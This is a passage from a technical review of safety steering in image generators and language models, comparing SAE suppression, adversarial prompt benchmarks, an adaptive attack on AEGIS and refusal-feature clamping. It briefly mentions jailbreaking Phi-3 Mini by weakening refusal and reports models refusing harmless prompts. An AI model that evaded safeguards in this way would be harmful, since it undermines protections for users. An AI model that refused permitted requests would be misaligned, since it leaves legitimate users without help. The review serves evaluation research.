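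Xue and colleagues tried three positions in FLUX.1 dev: the text encoder, the last of the 19 double-stream blocks (which they call the middle of the network), and the last of the 38 single-stream blocks (which they call the late part). Before any SAE is trained, a routing step scores each combination of position and operation, and SafeDIG uses the one with the highest score. The score rises when activation differences match the harm category and the image content, and when changes stay consistent across examples and denoising steps. It falls as cost increases.

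On FLUX.1, the full method reduced the attack success rate on sexual prompts from 44.56% to 30.29% at the prompt level (at least one unsafe image in ten) and from 16.49% to 7.98% at the image level. Across all seven categories, the prompt-level rate fell from 53.97% to 38.01% and the image-level rate from 24.74% to 11.51%. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, the same rates for sexual content fell from 68.00% to 44.71% and from 29.63% to 16.23%. These reductions are substantial, but nearly a third of the sexual prompts on FLUX.1 still produced at least one unsafe image.

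A separate study of the three positions is better evidence about transfer, because it compares each SAE before and after training on target data. Each cell gives the prompt-level rate, then the image-level rate.

| Position in FLUX.1 dev | Sexual, source data only | Sexual, adapted | All categories, source data only | All categories, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text encoder | 50.11% / 13.93% | 44.67% / 12.94% | 56.25% / 19.74% | 56.03% / 20.51% |
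| Middle | 51.22% / 16.17% | 43.44% / 11.79% | 60.69% / 24.25% | 54.28% / 18.93% |
| Late | 51.00% / 15.88% | 46.78% / 14.69% | 57.58% / 21.76% | 60.11% / 24.40% |

Without target data, the SAEs mostly failed on sexual content. All three raised the prompt-level rate above the unprotected model's 44.56%, and the middle SAE left the image-level rate almost unchanged. Adaptation made the middle SAE the best of the three, although its prompt-level rate was only about one point below the unprotected model's. In the late block, adaptation raised the overall rate at both levels. Xue and colleagues attribute this to the late block being close to the final rendering, where harmful content is hard to separate from visual detail.

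However, the source-only failure may have little to do with transfer. The middle SAE also barely reduced violence, which was in its training data. The image-level rate was 23.61%, compared with 23.65% for the unprotected model. For hate, another training category, the rate rose from 25.80% to 29.70%. Retraining the decoder with sexual prompts then lowered the violence rate to 17.91%. This suggests that the extra training partly repaired a weak SAE, in addition to any adaptation to the new category. Giving the decoder the same amount of extra training on source data alone would separate these explanations, but the paper reports no such control.

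Xue and colleagues also repeated the experiment with violence as the target and sexual content among the source categories. This time the middle SAE reduced violence from 23.65% to 18.36% at the image level without adaptation, and adaptation lowered it only to 17.90%. At the prompt level, the SAE raised violence from 51.96% to 55.32% without adaptation, and adaptation lowered it to 51.54%. In the late block, adaptation raised violence from 57.42% to 70.59% at the prompt level and from 21.90% to 29.59% at the image level.

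The unadapted middle result, about a fifth fewer unsafe pictures, is the paper's best evidence that SAE features can reduce an unseen category of harm. But I2P prompts can have several labels, and Xue and colleagues count a prompt under each one. They don't say whether the source data excluded violent prompts that also had another label, so violence may not have been entirely unseen.

The full method's advantage is harder to explain. The SAE at the best single position left overall rates of 54.28% and 18.93%, compared with 38.01% and 11.51% for SafeDIG. Routing without the adapted SAE gave 46.46% and 16.86%, lower than any SAE in the position study, even though the paper describes routing as only choosing where and how to intervene. An appendix mentions a rule that would allow, detoxify or drop a prompt according to its similarity to a list of unsafe concepts, but it doesn't make clear whether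 the main experiments used this rule. If they did, some of the reduction came from filtering prompts rather than from feature transfer.

The comparison with other methods also has problems. Xue and colleagues had to adapt all four of the other methods to these backbones themselves. They gave these methods the six source categories but no examples of the target, which SafeDIG did receive. For instance, they supplied SAFREE with keywords for every category except sexual content, and SAFREE's overall prompt-level rate on FLUX.1 was 61.34%, worse than with no protection. The evaluation uses all 4,703 I2P prompts, and the paper describes no held-out split, so some test prompts had probably been used in training.

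Evidence about side effects is limited. The position study reports CLIP scores between 26.2 and 27.8 and FID between 1.44 and 12.27, but it gives no CLIP score for the unprotected model. The paper reports neither metric for the full SafeDIG configuration. It also does not test safety-adjacent prompts, so its results do not show whether the method alters a harmless picture of a wound or a boxing match.

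Cywiński and Deja ran a cleaner test of whether a dictionary covers concepts missing from its training data, though with artistic styles instead of unsafe content. In an appendix to their January 2025 version, they trained an SAE on 25 of the 50 UnlearnCanvas styles. Removal succeeded in 99.76% of cases for those styles but only 51.00% for the other 25. Suppressing an unseen style also did more damage to the remaining styles, which the classifier still recognised in 67.38% of cases, compared with 99.23% when the suppressed style was in the training data.

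The SAE had not been trained on the unseen styles, but the researchers still had labelled pictures of them for choosing features. The likely explanation is that the SAE had no dedicated feature for those styles, and the closest available features also represented other styles. A developer facing a new harm would have the same difficulty and might also lack labelled examples.

### Adversarial prompts

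Xue and colleagues tested their SAEs on MMA-Diffusion after adapting the decoders to prompts from that set. The unprotected FLUX.1 rates were 46.34% at the prompt level and 15.49% at the image level. The middle SAE reduced the image-level rate to 13.32% but raised the prompt-level rate to 52.05%. The SAEs at the other two positions raised both rates. These results are poor given that the decoders had already been adapted to examples of the attack. Xue and colleagues did not report testing the full SafeDIG on MMA-Diffusion.

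Even this test may not have involved adversarial wording. The paper used the dataset's "target_prompt" entries, and the name suggests that these are the explicit prompts the attack imitates, not the disguised versions. After adaptation to MMA-Diffusion, the middle SAE's rates on I2P's sexual prompts were 43.89% and 12.02%, almost the same as after adaptation to I2P's own sexual prompts. This is some evidence that the choice of adaptation data mattered little.

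SAeUron's results depend heavily on the attack. Cywiński and Deja found that only 1.4% of prompts produced nudity after UnlearnDiffAtk had tuned them against SAeUron. In tests by Huang and colleagues, 58% of MMA-Diffusion prompts and 64% of Ring-A-Bell prompts still produced nudity with SAeUron, although neither set targets it. Differences in configuration may explain some of this gap. Even so, a safeguard that resists one tuned attack can evidently still fail on fixed prompts from another source.

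AEGIS, which uses dense directions, reduced the rate to 1% on MMA-Diffusion and 9% on Ring-A-Bell. For violence, the Ring-A-Bell rate fell from 49% to 3%. Since Huang and colleagues had selected the heads using visual synonyms, these results are good evidence that suppression transfers to unfamiliar wording. They are also evidence against the view that run-time steering is inherently weak against such prompts.

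Huang and colleagues then attacked AEGIS with full knowledge of its design. They adjusted a few tokens at the end of each prompt to make the selected heads' outputs less similar to the anchor, while keeping the prompt close to the original. Similarity fell, but the share of unsafe pictures stayed near zero. However, the attack did not optimise for unsafe pictures. As it put more weight on low similarity, the prompts drifted further from their original meaning, which could itself have removed the nudity or violence. An attack that optimises for unsafe output, as UnlearnDiffAtk does, would be a harder test.

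### New backbones

Xue and colleagues adapted SAeUron to two newer models, FLUX.1 dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. On both, it reduced the total number of unsafe images, but more prompts produced them. On FLUX.1, the image-level rate across all categories fell from 24.74% to 21.02%, while the prompt-level rate rose from 53.97% to 57.31%. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, the image-level rate fell from 45.71% to 39.64%, while the prompt-level rate rose from 77.79% to 84.11%.

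That is weak protection, but it may not be a fair measure of SAeUron. The original method had almost no effect outside nudity even on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and Xue and colleagues' own source-only SAEs show much the same pattern on FLUX.1. Their training procedure could explain both results. In their fixed-budget experiments, they limited training to 900 stored activation samples per position.

Huang and colleagues also select new heads for each backbone, so only the AEGIS procedure transfers. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, AEGIS reduced the nudity rate from 33% to 2% on I2P and from 82% to 17% on Ring-A-Bell. It was less effective on FLUX.1, where the rate fell from 37.00% to 13.43% on I2P and from 39.00% to 7.46% on MMA-Diffusion. On that model, 47.76% of Ring-A-Bell prompts and 39.70% of visual synonyms still produced nudity.

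The FLUX.1 figures may be unreliable. Nearly all the nudity rates for protected models are multiples of 1/67, which suggests 67 prompts, while the unprotected rates fit sets of 100 and 95, so the before and after figures may come from different prompts. The paper's unprotected rate for violence on Ring-A-Bell, 86.32%, is the same as its rate for nudity, which looks like a copying error. AEGIS's rate on that violence test was 12.34%, but a simple negative prompt (a written description of what to avoid) did nearly as well, at 15.32%.

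In June 2026, Poppi and colleagues took a direction fitted on one model and reused it in an unrelated one. A direction from one model normally has no meaning in another, so they learned a translation between the two. They began with a language model, such as Llama 3.1 8B, and 1,000 pairs of safe and unsafe prompts. For each prompt, they averaged the final layer's activations over all tokens. They then took the mean difference between the safe and unsafe averages as a dense safety direction, $v_s$.

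Next they passed 27,000 harmless texts through both the language model and the image generator's text encoder, and fitted a map $T$ from the first set of activations to the second. They tried a map restricted to a rotation, a linear map fitted by ridge regression, and a small neural network. The translated direction and the resulting change to each token's activation $h$ are

$$v_t = \rho\,\lVert v_s \rVert\,\frac{T(v_s)}{\lVert T(v_s) \rVert}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha\,v_t$$

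where $\rho$ corrects for the typical difference in activation size between the two models. Fitting the map requires no unsafe prompts for the image model.

These results are for I2P, with Llama 3.1 8B as the source model. Each cell gives the attack success rate, followed by FID on harmless captions. The native direction comes from running unsafe and safe prompts through the target model's own text encoder.

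| Intervention | FLUX.1 schnell | FLUX.1 dev | Qwen-Image | Z-Image-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% / 29.2 | 28.6% / 34.5 | 38.4% / 31.5 | 30.4% / 31.7 |
| Random vector | 28.1% / 31.8 | 29.9% / 36.6 | 22.2% / 42.1 | 17.1% / 45.8 |
| Native direction | 8.5% / 35.3 | 9.6% / 43.5 | 16.3% / 34.6 | 9.1% / 42.1 |
| Translated, linear map | 11.0% / 35.5 | 12.4% / 42.4 | 17.1% / 33.9 | 10.5% / 42.2 |
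| Translated, rotation | 3.8% / 34.4 | 3.5% / 49.1 | 8.7% / 43.1 | 0.2% / 73.5 |

The linear map's results are close to the native direction's on all four models, with similar picture quality. On the two FLUX.1 models, a random vector had little effect, so the translated direction must carry information about safety. The evidence is weaker for Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo, where a random vector also removed over 40% of the unsafe pictures and worsened FID, so general damage may explain part of the reduction. The rotation's near-perfect result on Z-Image-Turbo came with an FID of 73.5 and a CLIP similarity of 0.249, lower than the random vector's 0.274.

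The pattern was similar on MMA-Diffusion. For FLUX.1 dev, the rate fell from 21.1% to 4.5% with the linear map and to 2.0% with the rotation, while with a random vector it was 21.8%. Poppi and colleagues also steered a video generator, Wan2.2, through its text encoder. Unsafe output fell as they strengthened the intervention, reaching about 7% at the highest setting with Llama 3.1 and the rotation.

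Of the four papers, this one has the strongest evidence for reusing fitted values across backbones, but its results are narrower than a universal safety direction would suggest. The method translates the direction from one text model to another and never applies it in the denoiser. In Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo, the text encoder is itself a Qwen language or vision-language model. The 1,000 prompt pairs also cover the same kinds of harm as I2P, so the experiment tests a new backbone but not a new category of harm. The method adds the same vector to every token of every prompt, so harmless requests get the full correction too.

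## What suppression does to harmless image prompts

A safeguard that adds the same vector to every prompt also changes the images produced by harmless prompts, such as those for birthday cakes and city skylines. A more selective safeguard can still treat a prompt for a first-aid class like one for a stabbing. These errors make the model worse for legitimate users in four ways, each of which needs a different test.

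### Four costs

| Cost | What the user sees | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged prompt | A refusal, a blank picture or a correction that the prompt did not need | Count how often harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones trigger the safeguard |
| Altered content | A good picture that lacks something the prompt asked for | Compare pictures made with and without the safeguard from the same prompt and the same random noise |
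| Lost neighbour | A failure to draw something close in meaning to the suppressed concept | Prompt for neighbouring concepts by name and check the pictures with a classifier |
| Lower general quality | Distorted pictures, or a poorer match with prompts of every kind | Compute FID and CLIP score on COCO captions |

Suppression without a gate or filter never flags a prompt, so its over-refusal rate can be zero even if it alters every harmless image.

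Altered content is easy to overlook because the picture may still look excellent. Someone who asks for a surgeon at work might get a well-lit portrait of a man in a clean shirt, and only a comparison with the unprotected model's picture would show that the safeguard removed the operation. The LPIPS metric automates such comparisons by passing two pictures through an image-recognition network and measuring how far apart the resulting activations are. Identical pictures score 0. LPIPS doesn't measure whether a change matters to the user, so a new background can raise the score as much as a missing operation.

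When SAeUron removed dogs, it also damaged images of cats, a neighbouring concept. Suppressing nudity for safety could similarly damage images of swimwear, breastfeeding and classical sculpture, and suppressing violence could damage images of boxing, surgery and war memorials.

### What COCO scores hide

Many papers take their harmless prompts only from COCO. *When Safety Collides* (2026) proposes CASG, which steers each image away from the one category of harm that best fits it. The paper tests safety on four sets of unsafe prompts, but its only harmless prompts are 1,000 COCO captions, and it scores the resulting images with CLIP and FID.

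Averaging scores over such captions makes rare damage hard to see. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 captions are safety-adjacent and a safeguard ruins all ten pictures, cutting their CLIP scores from 31 to 20. The average falls by only 0.11, which most readers would take for no change. FID is no better at detecting this damage because it also describes the whole collection.

CLIP scores also miss changes that still fit the caption. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *What Concepts Lie Within?*, where they report LPIPS alongside the usual scores. They suppressed sexual content in FLUX.1 dev using seven methods, including their own, AHV-D&S, which weakens the model's attention to risky words. They then generated pictures from 1,000 COCO captions. They computed FID against the unprotected model's pictures instead of photographs, so it measures change more than quality.

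In the table, the risk ratio is the number of pictures NudeNet flags with the safeguard divided by the number it flags without the safeguard. EA is a fine-tuning method designed for diffusion transformers.

| Method | Risk ratio, sexual prompts | CLIP score | FID | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 100.0% | 30.96 | – | – |
| UCE | 66.7% | 31.07 | 21.90 | 0.28 |
| EA | 61.3% | 30.97 | 23.30 | 0.28 |
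| CASG | 79.3% | 31.00 | 26.60 | 0.11 |
| SAFREE | 90.1% | 30.94 | 38.71 | 0.31 |
| AHV-D&S | 45.9% | 30.84 | 22.16 | 0.07 |

FID and CLIP scores alone are not enough to judge how much UCE affects harmless requests. UCE has the best FID of all seven methods and a slightly higher CLIP score than the unprotected model, but its LPIPS is four times that of AHV-D&S. In one of the paper's examples, both UCE and EA changed the composition of a mirror selfie.

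Human ratings also suggest that many pictures changed without getting worse. Three annotators rated pictures from 100 COCO prompts on a scale of 1 to 5. AHV-D&S scored 4.55 for image quality and 4.66 for fidelity to the prompt, while the unprotected model scored 4.53 and 4.70. For similarity to the unprotected model's picture, however, AHV-D&S scored only 3.52 and EA scored 3.11. Someone generating a single picture would not notice the change, but someone refining a design with a fixed random seed might.

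### Benchmarks of over-refusal

*OVERT* (2025), a benchmark of over-refusal in text-to-image models, supplies the safety-adjacent prompts that COCO lacks. It has 4,600 harmless prompts that look risky, across nine safety-related categories, and 1,785 unsafe prompts. Testers need both sets because a system with no safeguard would score perfectly on the harmless one. Constructing the prompts with an automatic pipeline made a large benchmark practical, but synthetic prompts may be more uniform than what users type.

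*SafeEditor* (2025), which repairs unsafe pictures after generation, uses OVERT to report an over-refusal rate alongside its safety scores. This test needs adapting for feature suppression, which returns a picture for every prompt. The refusal count would be zero even if the method had removed the wound from every picture of a nurse dressing one. A more informative test would use a vision-language model to check whether each picture shows what the prompt requested, and run the same check on the unprotected model's pictures. For a system with a gate, testers can also count how often the gate opens.

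The test of AEGIS on harmless lookalikes had a similar purpose, but it relied on the CLIP score.

### Why broader coverage costs more

A safeguard against seven kinds of harm has to detect more concepts than a safeguard against nudity alone, so it has more chances to interfere with harmless prompts. Park and colleagues studied this trade-off between coverage and selectivity in the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4, which represents a word or phrase as a vector of 768 numbers. They used a language model to write 30 unsafe terms for each of I2P's seven categories.

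From a list of terms they compute a subspace, the $k$ directions that together capture as much as possible of the terms' vectors. SAFREE and similar methods use such a subspace as something to remove. If the columns of $U$ are the $k$ directions, removing them from a vector $e$ gives

$$e' = e - UU^{\top}e$$

and Park and colleagues then rescale the result to length 1. For one subspace to serve against all unsafe content, the categories would need to have directions in common.

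In this text encoder, unsafe categories such as self-harm, hate and sexual content share few directions, only slightly more than unrelated harmless categories do. On a scale from 0 (no shared directions) to 1 (identical subspaces), two unsafe categories overlapped by 0.028 on average, compared with 0.021 for unrelated harmless categories and 0.076 for groups of dog breeds. Random subspaces of the same size would overlap by about 0.01.

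Even for the same unsafe category, two estimates made from separate samples of terms overlapped by only 0.342 with 5 terms per sample, 0.563 with 10 and 0.646 with 20. Estimates for harmless categories overlapped only slightly more, at 0.372, 0.618 and 0.728. The instability therefore comes mainly from estimating directions from short lists, rather than from anything unusual about unsafe language. Two separate samples of 20 terms cannot be drawn from a list of 30, and the paper does not explain how it obtained the figures for that sample size.

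#### Coverage of an unseen category

The most direct test of transfer leaves one category out. Park and colleagues first define the coverage of a set of terms $\mathcal{P}$ as the average share of each term's squared length that lies in the subspace:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\mathcal{P};U) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{P}}\left[\frac{\lVert U^{\top}e_s\rVert_2^2}{\lVert e_s\rVert_2^2}\right]$$

Here $e_s$ is the vector for term $s$. They build a subspace $U_{-c}$ from six categories, leaving out category $c$, and compute the held-out transfer ratio

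$$\mathrm{HTR}_k(c) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\mathcal{P}_c;U_{-c})}{\mathrm{Cov}(\mathcal{P}_{-c};U_{-c})}$$

A ratio near 1 would mean that the subspace covers the unseen category as well as it covers the six that defined it. The measured ratios were well below 1 and varied between categories, and adding directions did not bring them up to 1.

Part of the gap may come from the test's design. The denominator appears to use the same terms that defined the subspace, and a subspace fits those terms better than new ones from the same categories. Testing new terms from the six known categories would show how much of the loss comes from changing the category. Even so, the result doesn't support the idea that a list of known harms will cover an unlisted one.

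#### How many directions unsafe language needs

A developer could respond by removing more directions. Park and colleagues estimate how many this would take with the effective rank,

$$\mathrm{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_j p_j \log p_j\Big)$$

where $p_j$ is the share of the terms' total variation that lies along the $j$-th principal direction. If all the variation lies along one direction, the effective rank is 1, and if it is spread evenly over 20, the effective rank is 20. It was about 22 for a single category and 187.47 for all seven pooled, which is nearly a quarter of the 768 dimensions available.

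These values show that a few directions cannot capture the 210 terms, but they don't show that unsafe language is unusually diverse. Thirty terms can have an effective rank of at most 29, and 210 terms at most 209, so any list of clearly different words might score almost as high. The paper gives no figure for harmless lists of the same length. The two values are also hard to reconcile, because under the printed formula, seven lists with an effective rank of 22 each could reach only about 160 when pooled.

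#### Harmless terms near the boundary

Removing many directions would do little harm if they weren't involved in representing harmless language. To test this, Park and colleagues collected safety-adjacent terms from combat sports, historical conflict, action entertainment, medical emergencies, and hunting and butchery. They trained a linear classifier to separate unsafe terms from general harmless ones such as "mountain" and "bread", then tested it on terms that weren't in its training data.

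| Terms | Share classified as unsafe |
|---|---|
| Unsafe | 94.5% |
| Safety-adjacent | 27.0% |
| General harmless | 3.4% |

The classifier works well by ordinary standards, but its false-positive rate is about eight times higher for safety-adjacent terms than for general ones. Testing only general terms would have missed nearly all of this problem.

"Doctor", "nurse" and "cooking" appear in both the general and the safety-adjacent word lists, which probably makes the two groups look more alike than they are. "Bleeding" is on both the self-harm and the medical lists, so the classifier cannot be right about it in both cases. A single word doesn't show whether the bleeding belongs to a first-aid lesson or a suicide attempt, but a full prompt usually would.

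Park and colleagues then removed a pooled unsafe subspace from each term's vector. They measured how far the vector moved and how many of its ten nearest neighbours in the vocabulary it kept. Unsafe terms changed most, followed by safety-adjacent terms and then general harmless terms. Removing more directions damaged the safety-adjacent terms further and began to affect the general ones. The order was the same in two other text encoders, T5 and a larger version of CLIP.

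This is good evidence of a trade-off for methods that remove one fixed subspace from every prompt, but it applies only indirectly to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The paper analyzes the text encoder and leaves the denoiser's internal activations to future work. Suppressing an SAE feature also has no effect where that feature is inactive, so a developer could suppress 200 features without changing the image from a prompt that activates none of them. The damage would depend on how often those features are active on pictures of boxers or paramedics, which these experiments don't measure. The paper also shows its safety-adjacent images only as examples and doesn't report how often such images were altered.

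The analysis applies more closely to Kim and Ghadiyaram's method, which makes the same subtraction in the text encoder for every prompt.

### Damage to neighbouring concepts

Researchers have directly measured how removing one concept damages neighbouring ones, but mostly for weight editing. In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) built the NetFive test from 25 ImageNet categories in five groups: dogs, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings and equipment. They removed one concept at a time by training the model to treat its name like an empty prompt. They then generated 500 pictures for each concept in the set and counted how many had the correct label among an ImageNet classifier's top five predictions.

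Removing a concept mostly damaged closely related ones. When the English springer, a breed of spaniel, was removed, the model became much worse at drawing the other four dog breeds, while most unrelated concepts hardly changed. The damage was also asymmetric, so how much removing A harms B doesn't predict how much removing B harms A. A developer therefore has to test the concepts closely related to each one being removed.

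Two unrelated concepts, the oboe and the bell cote (a small structure that holds church bells), got worse whatever Bui and colleagues removed. The original model had drawn each recognisably only about 60% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for most other concepts. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the sensitive concepts were the bell cote and the projector, which that model also drew poorly to begin with. Concepts that a model has barely learned may therefore get worse even when they are unrelated to the harm being suppressed, and everyday captions are a poor way to find them.

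Redirecting the concept "English springer" to another spaniel preserved other concepts better than redirecting it to an empty prompt or to something unrelated. Redirecting it to a synonym did even less damage but failed to remove the concept.

A larger benchmark found heavier losses. Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, present SEE, which combines 79 everyday objects with three sizes, three colours and three materials. Each object has 64 prompts, from "car" to "small red wooden car", which makes 5,056 in all. They tested six weight-editing methods on Stable Diffusion, with four pictures per prompt, and used CLIP and three vision-language models to check what the pictures showed. These are the results with CLIP as the judge:

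| Method | Removed concept still drawn | Other concepts drawn correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 92.70% | 92.17% |
| UCE | 30.00% | 66.85% |
| RECE | 23.08% | 57.62% |
| MACE | 28.68% | 55.47% |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.70% | 54.90% |
| ESD | 32.80% | 53.90% |
| SPM | 34.44% | 53.30% |

Even UCE, the least damaging method, lost about a quarter of the concepts it should have kept. Accuracy was lowest for the concepts closest in meaning to the removed one, which agrees with the local pattern in NetFive. Local harm alone doesn't easily explain the overall averages, because if removing one of 79 objects harmed only those similar in meaning, average accuracy on all the other objects would barely fall.

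The attributes in SEE's prompts may account for part of the difference. In one example, after "blue couch" was removed with each of the six methods, none of the edited models could draw a blue chair. Every object in SEE appears with the same nine attributes, so an edit that disturbs "blue" can affect prompts about all 79 objects.

Attributes also moved to the wrong object. Saha and colleagues wrote prompts that gave the removed object an attribute and paired it with an object to be kept. After they removed "bench", for example, a prompt for a wooden bench and a bird produced a wooden bird. The second object wrongly took on the attribute in 35% of pictures from the unedited model, and in 52% to 61% after removal, depending on the method. A test that checks only whether a bird is present would miss this change in content.

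Despite doing this much damage, the six methods did not fully remove their targets. After they removed a broad category such as "vehicle", prompts for a member of it, such as "car", still worked. In six of the eleven broad categories, every method left the removed category recognisable in over 87% of the pictures generated from such prompts.

However, more thorough removal tends to do more damage. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, removed ten objects and three artistic styles with seven methods and tested the edited models on unrelated concepts. Classification accuracy on those concepts was 75.0% with UCE but only 52.2% with gradient ascent, which trains the model to make the removed concept less likely. The methods that best resisted attempts to recover the removed concept often harmed other concepts more. The results table doesn't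 include the unedited model's accuracy on the unrelated concepts, so readers can use it to rank the methods but not to tell how much accuracy each one lost.

These figures cannot be used to estimate the damage from run-time suppression, because a weight edit affects every prompt that uses the edited weights. On UnlearnCanvas, SAeUron preserved other objects far better than ESD and UCE, though not quite as well as SalUn. Run-time suppression probably also damages neighbouring concepts, since they share features as well as weights.

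The tests also leave out the harmless concepts closest to the suppressed ones. Saha and colleagues omitted COCO's "person" category, where side effects of removing nudity would be most expected. Bui and colleagues removed "nudity" and "gun" and found little effect on NetFive apart from the two fragile concepts. But NetFive contains no swimmers, statues or soldiers, so the test could not have detected damage to concepts close to nudity or guns.

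### Smaller changes in a diffusion transformer

AHV-D&S is the best counterexample to the idea that suppression must visibly disturb ordinary pictures. It works on attention heads, of which FLUX.1 dev has 1,368. For each token of the prompt, Zhang and colleagues measure how strongly the image patches attend to it in every head, using only the 5% of patches that attend most. The resulting vector $v_t$ has 1,368 numbers and works as a signature of what token $t$ contributes to the picture. The method compares it with stored signatures $r_i$ of risky concepts and $s_j$ of 100 everyday objects:

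$$\Phi_k(t) = \max_i\Big[\cos(v_t,r_i) - \beta_{i,k}\max_j\cos(v_t,s_j)\Big]$$

The method subtracts $\alpha\,\Phi_k(t)$ from the raw attention that image patches give to that token only if the score $\Phi_k(t)$ in head $k$ is positive. The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength. The factor $\beta_{i,k}$ is normally 1 but falls below 1 in heads that respond more to the risky concept than to everyday objects, so the method intervenes more readily in those heads.

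This selectivity probably helps explain the low LPIPS of 0.07 on COCO, since most words in everyday captions should resemble the stored objects more than the risky concepts. On a second model, Qwen-Image, the method cut the risk ratio for sexual content to 38.0%, with an LPIPS of 0.09 and no loss in CLIP score. These results suggest that a run-time method can remove more than half of the flagged pictures while changing ordinary ones only slightly.

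The method affected harmless images more when it covered more kinds of harm. Zhang and colleagues replaced the single sexual signature with four, for blood, horror, weapons and drugs. Risk ratios fell to between 22.7% and 52.3%, while every other method stayed above 75% in all four categories. But LPIPS on harmless captions rose from 0.07 for sexual content alone to 0.12, and FID rose from 22.16 to 28.56. The kinds of harm changed along with their number, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of covering more categories. CASG, which steers away from one category at a time, had no such increase, but it left between 75.2% and 94.2% of the harmful pictures.

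Raising the suppression strength $\alpha$ from 30 to 300 cut the risk ratio for sexual content from 63.1% to 29.7%, but harmless pictures matched their captions less well and differed more from the originals. The default of 50 is a compromise, and operators can change it.

Zhang and colleagues define harmless content as non-sensitive material such as COCO captions, so their results don't cover safety-adjacent prompts. The method's design gives reason to expect more trouble with those prompts. In one example, it correctly suppressed the tokens "body" and "skin" in a sexual prompt, but the same words occur in requests for images of skincare and swimming. The adjustment to $\beta_{i,k}$ is meant to catch ambiguously risky words, which are common in safety-adjacent prompts. Zhang and colleagues also expect small losses in fidelity to be more likely on prompts about people.

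The average CLIP score fell by 0.12 in the sexual-content test, about as much as if the method had ruined the images for ten of the 1,000 captions and left the rest unchanged. The low LPIPS is also an average, so it doesn't rule this out. Breaking down the results by subject, or testing a few hundred prompts about athletes, patients and sculpture, would show whether the damage is slight and widespread or concentrated in a few kinds of request.

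## Transfer and side effects in language models

Developers can make a language model safer by suppressing an internal feature that carries harmful knowledge or toxic language, much as developers of image models suppress nudity, or by amplifying a feature that makes the model refuse requests. Much of the research on language models amplifies refusal, so its results apply only indirectly to suppression.

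The two operations reach different inputs. Suppression subtracts some or all of a feature's contribution, $z_i\,d_i$, so it changes nothing where the feature is inactive. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, instead clamp a refusal feature, which means that they fix its strength at a constant $c$. With the SAE's reconstruction error added back, the activation becomes

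$$x' = x + (c - z_i)\,d_i$$

When the feature is inactive, $z_i$ is zero and the clamp adds the full $c\,d_i$. The clamp therefore pushes the model towards refusal at least as strongly on a question about long division as on a request for a bomb recipe, which may already activate the feature. So amplification should cause broader side effects than suppression, and the losses from amplification are a poor estimate of the losses from suppression.

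A model with amplified refusal turns down harmless requests, while a model with suppressed biology knowledge would be more likely to answer ordinary biology questions badly. O'Brien and colleagues cite one study of suppression, by Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), which found that suppressing SAE features can make a model unlearn biology knowledge. They also cite Shabalin and colleagues (2024), who weakened refusal in the small model Phi-3 Mini to jailbreak it, or get harmful answers despite its safety training.

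### The cost of amplifying refusal

In a paper first posted in November 2024, O'Brien and colleagues were the first to report that amplifying a refusal feature makes a model refuse harmless requests and get worse at unrelated tasks. They trained a TopK SAE on the residual stream after the sixth layer of Phi-3 Mini. The SAE has 24,576 features and uses 32 at a time.

To find candidate features, they asked the model for a manual on making Molotov cocktails and recorded which features were active on at least two tokens of its refusal, which left fewer than 100. They then clamped candidates to an activation of 12 and measured refusals on 250 prompts from WildGuard. Feature 22373 raised refusals of unsafe prompts most strongly and consistently.

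The table compares two clamp values with the unsteered model and with a system prompt that tells the model to consider safety before answering. XSTest pairs plainly unsafe prompts with harmless ones that share their vocabulary, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. The last three columns give accuracy on questions about general knowledge (MMLU) and common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), and on arithmetic word problems (GSM8K).

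| Setting | Unsafe refused, WildGuard | Unsafe refused, XSTest | Harmless refused, WildGuard | Harmless refused, XSTest | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 58.33% | 90.50% | 6.03% | 21.60% | 68.80% | 65.00% | 82.50% |
| System prompt | 69.50% | 96.50% | 18.10% | 55.20% | 68.00% | 67.20% | 83.50% |
| Clamp at 10 | 90.65% | 92.00% | 40.63% | 36.40% | 58.62% | 60.11% | 69.98% |
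| Clamp at 12 | 96.02% | 94.00% | 68.36% | 45.60% | 35.98% | 53.82% | 35.56% |

Clamping the feature made the model more likely to refuse both harmful and harmless prompts, without making it better at telling them apart. At a clamp of 10, refusals rose by 32 percentage points on WildGuard's unsafe prompts and 35 on its harmless ones. At 12, they rose by 38 and 62 points, respectively.

The stronger clamp, at 12, also greatly reduced the model's benchmark scores. Its MMLU score fell from 69% without steering to 36%, where guessing among the four options would score 25%. Its GSM8K score fell by more than half.

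O'Brien and colleagues checked the benchmark answers for refusals and found none, so refusals do not explain these losses. Accuracy fell in all the main groups of MMLU subjects, including harmless ones such as maths. The steered model also chose option C far more often than any other, which suggests that the clamp interfered with working out answers regardless of topic.

A second feature, unrelated to safety, caused similar damage. Clamping feature 216, which makes the model talk about Western philosophy, sometimes reduced benchmark accuracy more than clamping the refusal feature did. In one answer, the model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. A plausible explanation is that holding any feature at a high value gives later layers activations unlike those they normally receive, but the paper does not test a mechanism.

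The side effects also depend on which feature is amplified. Amplifying another refusal feature, 20528, raised refusals on WildGuard to 79.10% for unsafe prompts and only 19.47% for harmless ones, a wider gap than in the unsteered model. It still lowered MMLU accuracy to 57.51%. Amplifying both features together raised refusals of harmless WildGuard prompts to 90.26% and lowered MMLU accuracy to 25.97%, about the score expected from random guessing.

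#### Weaker clamps

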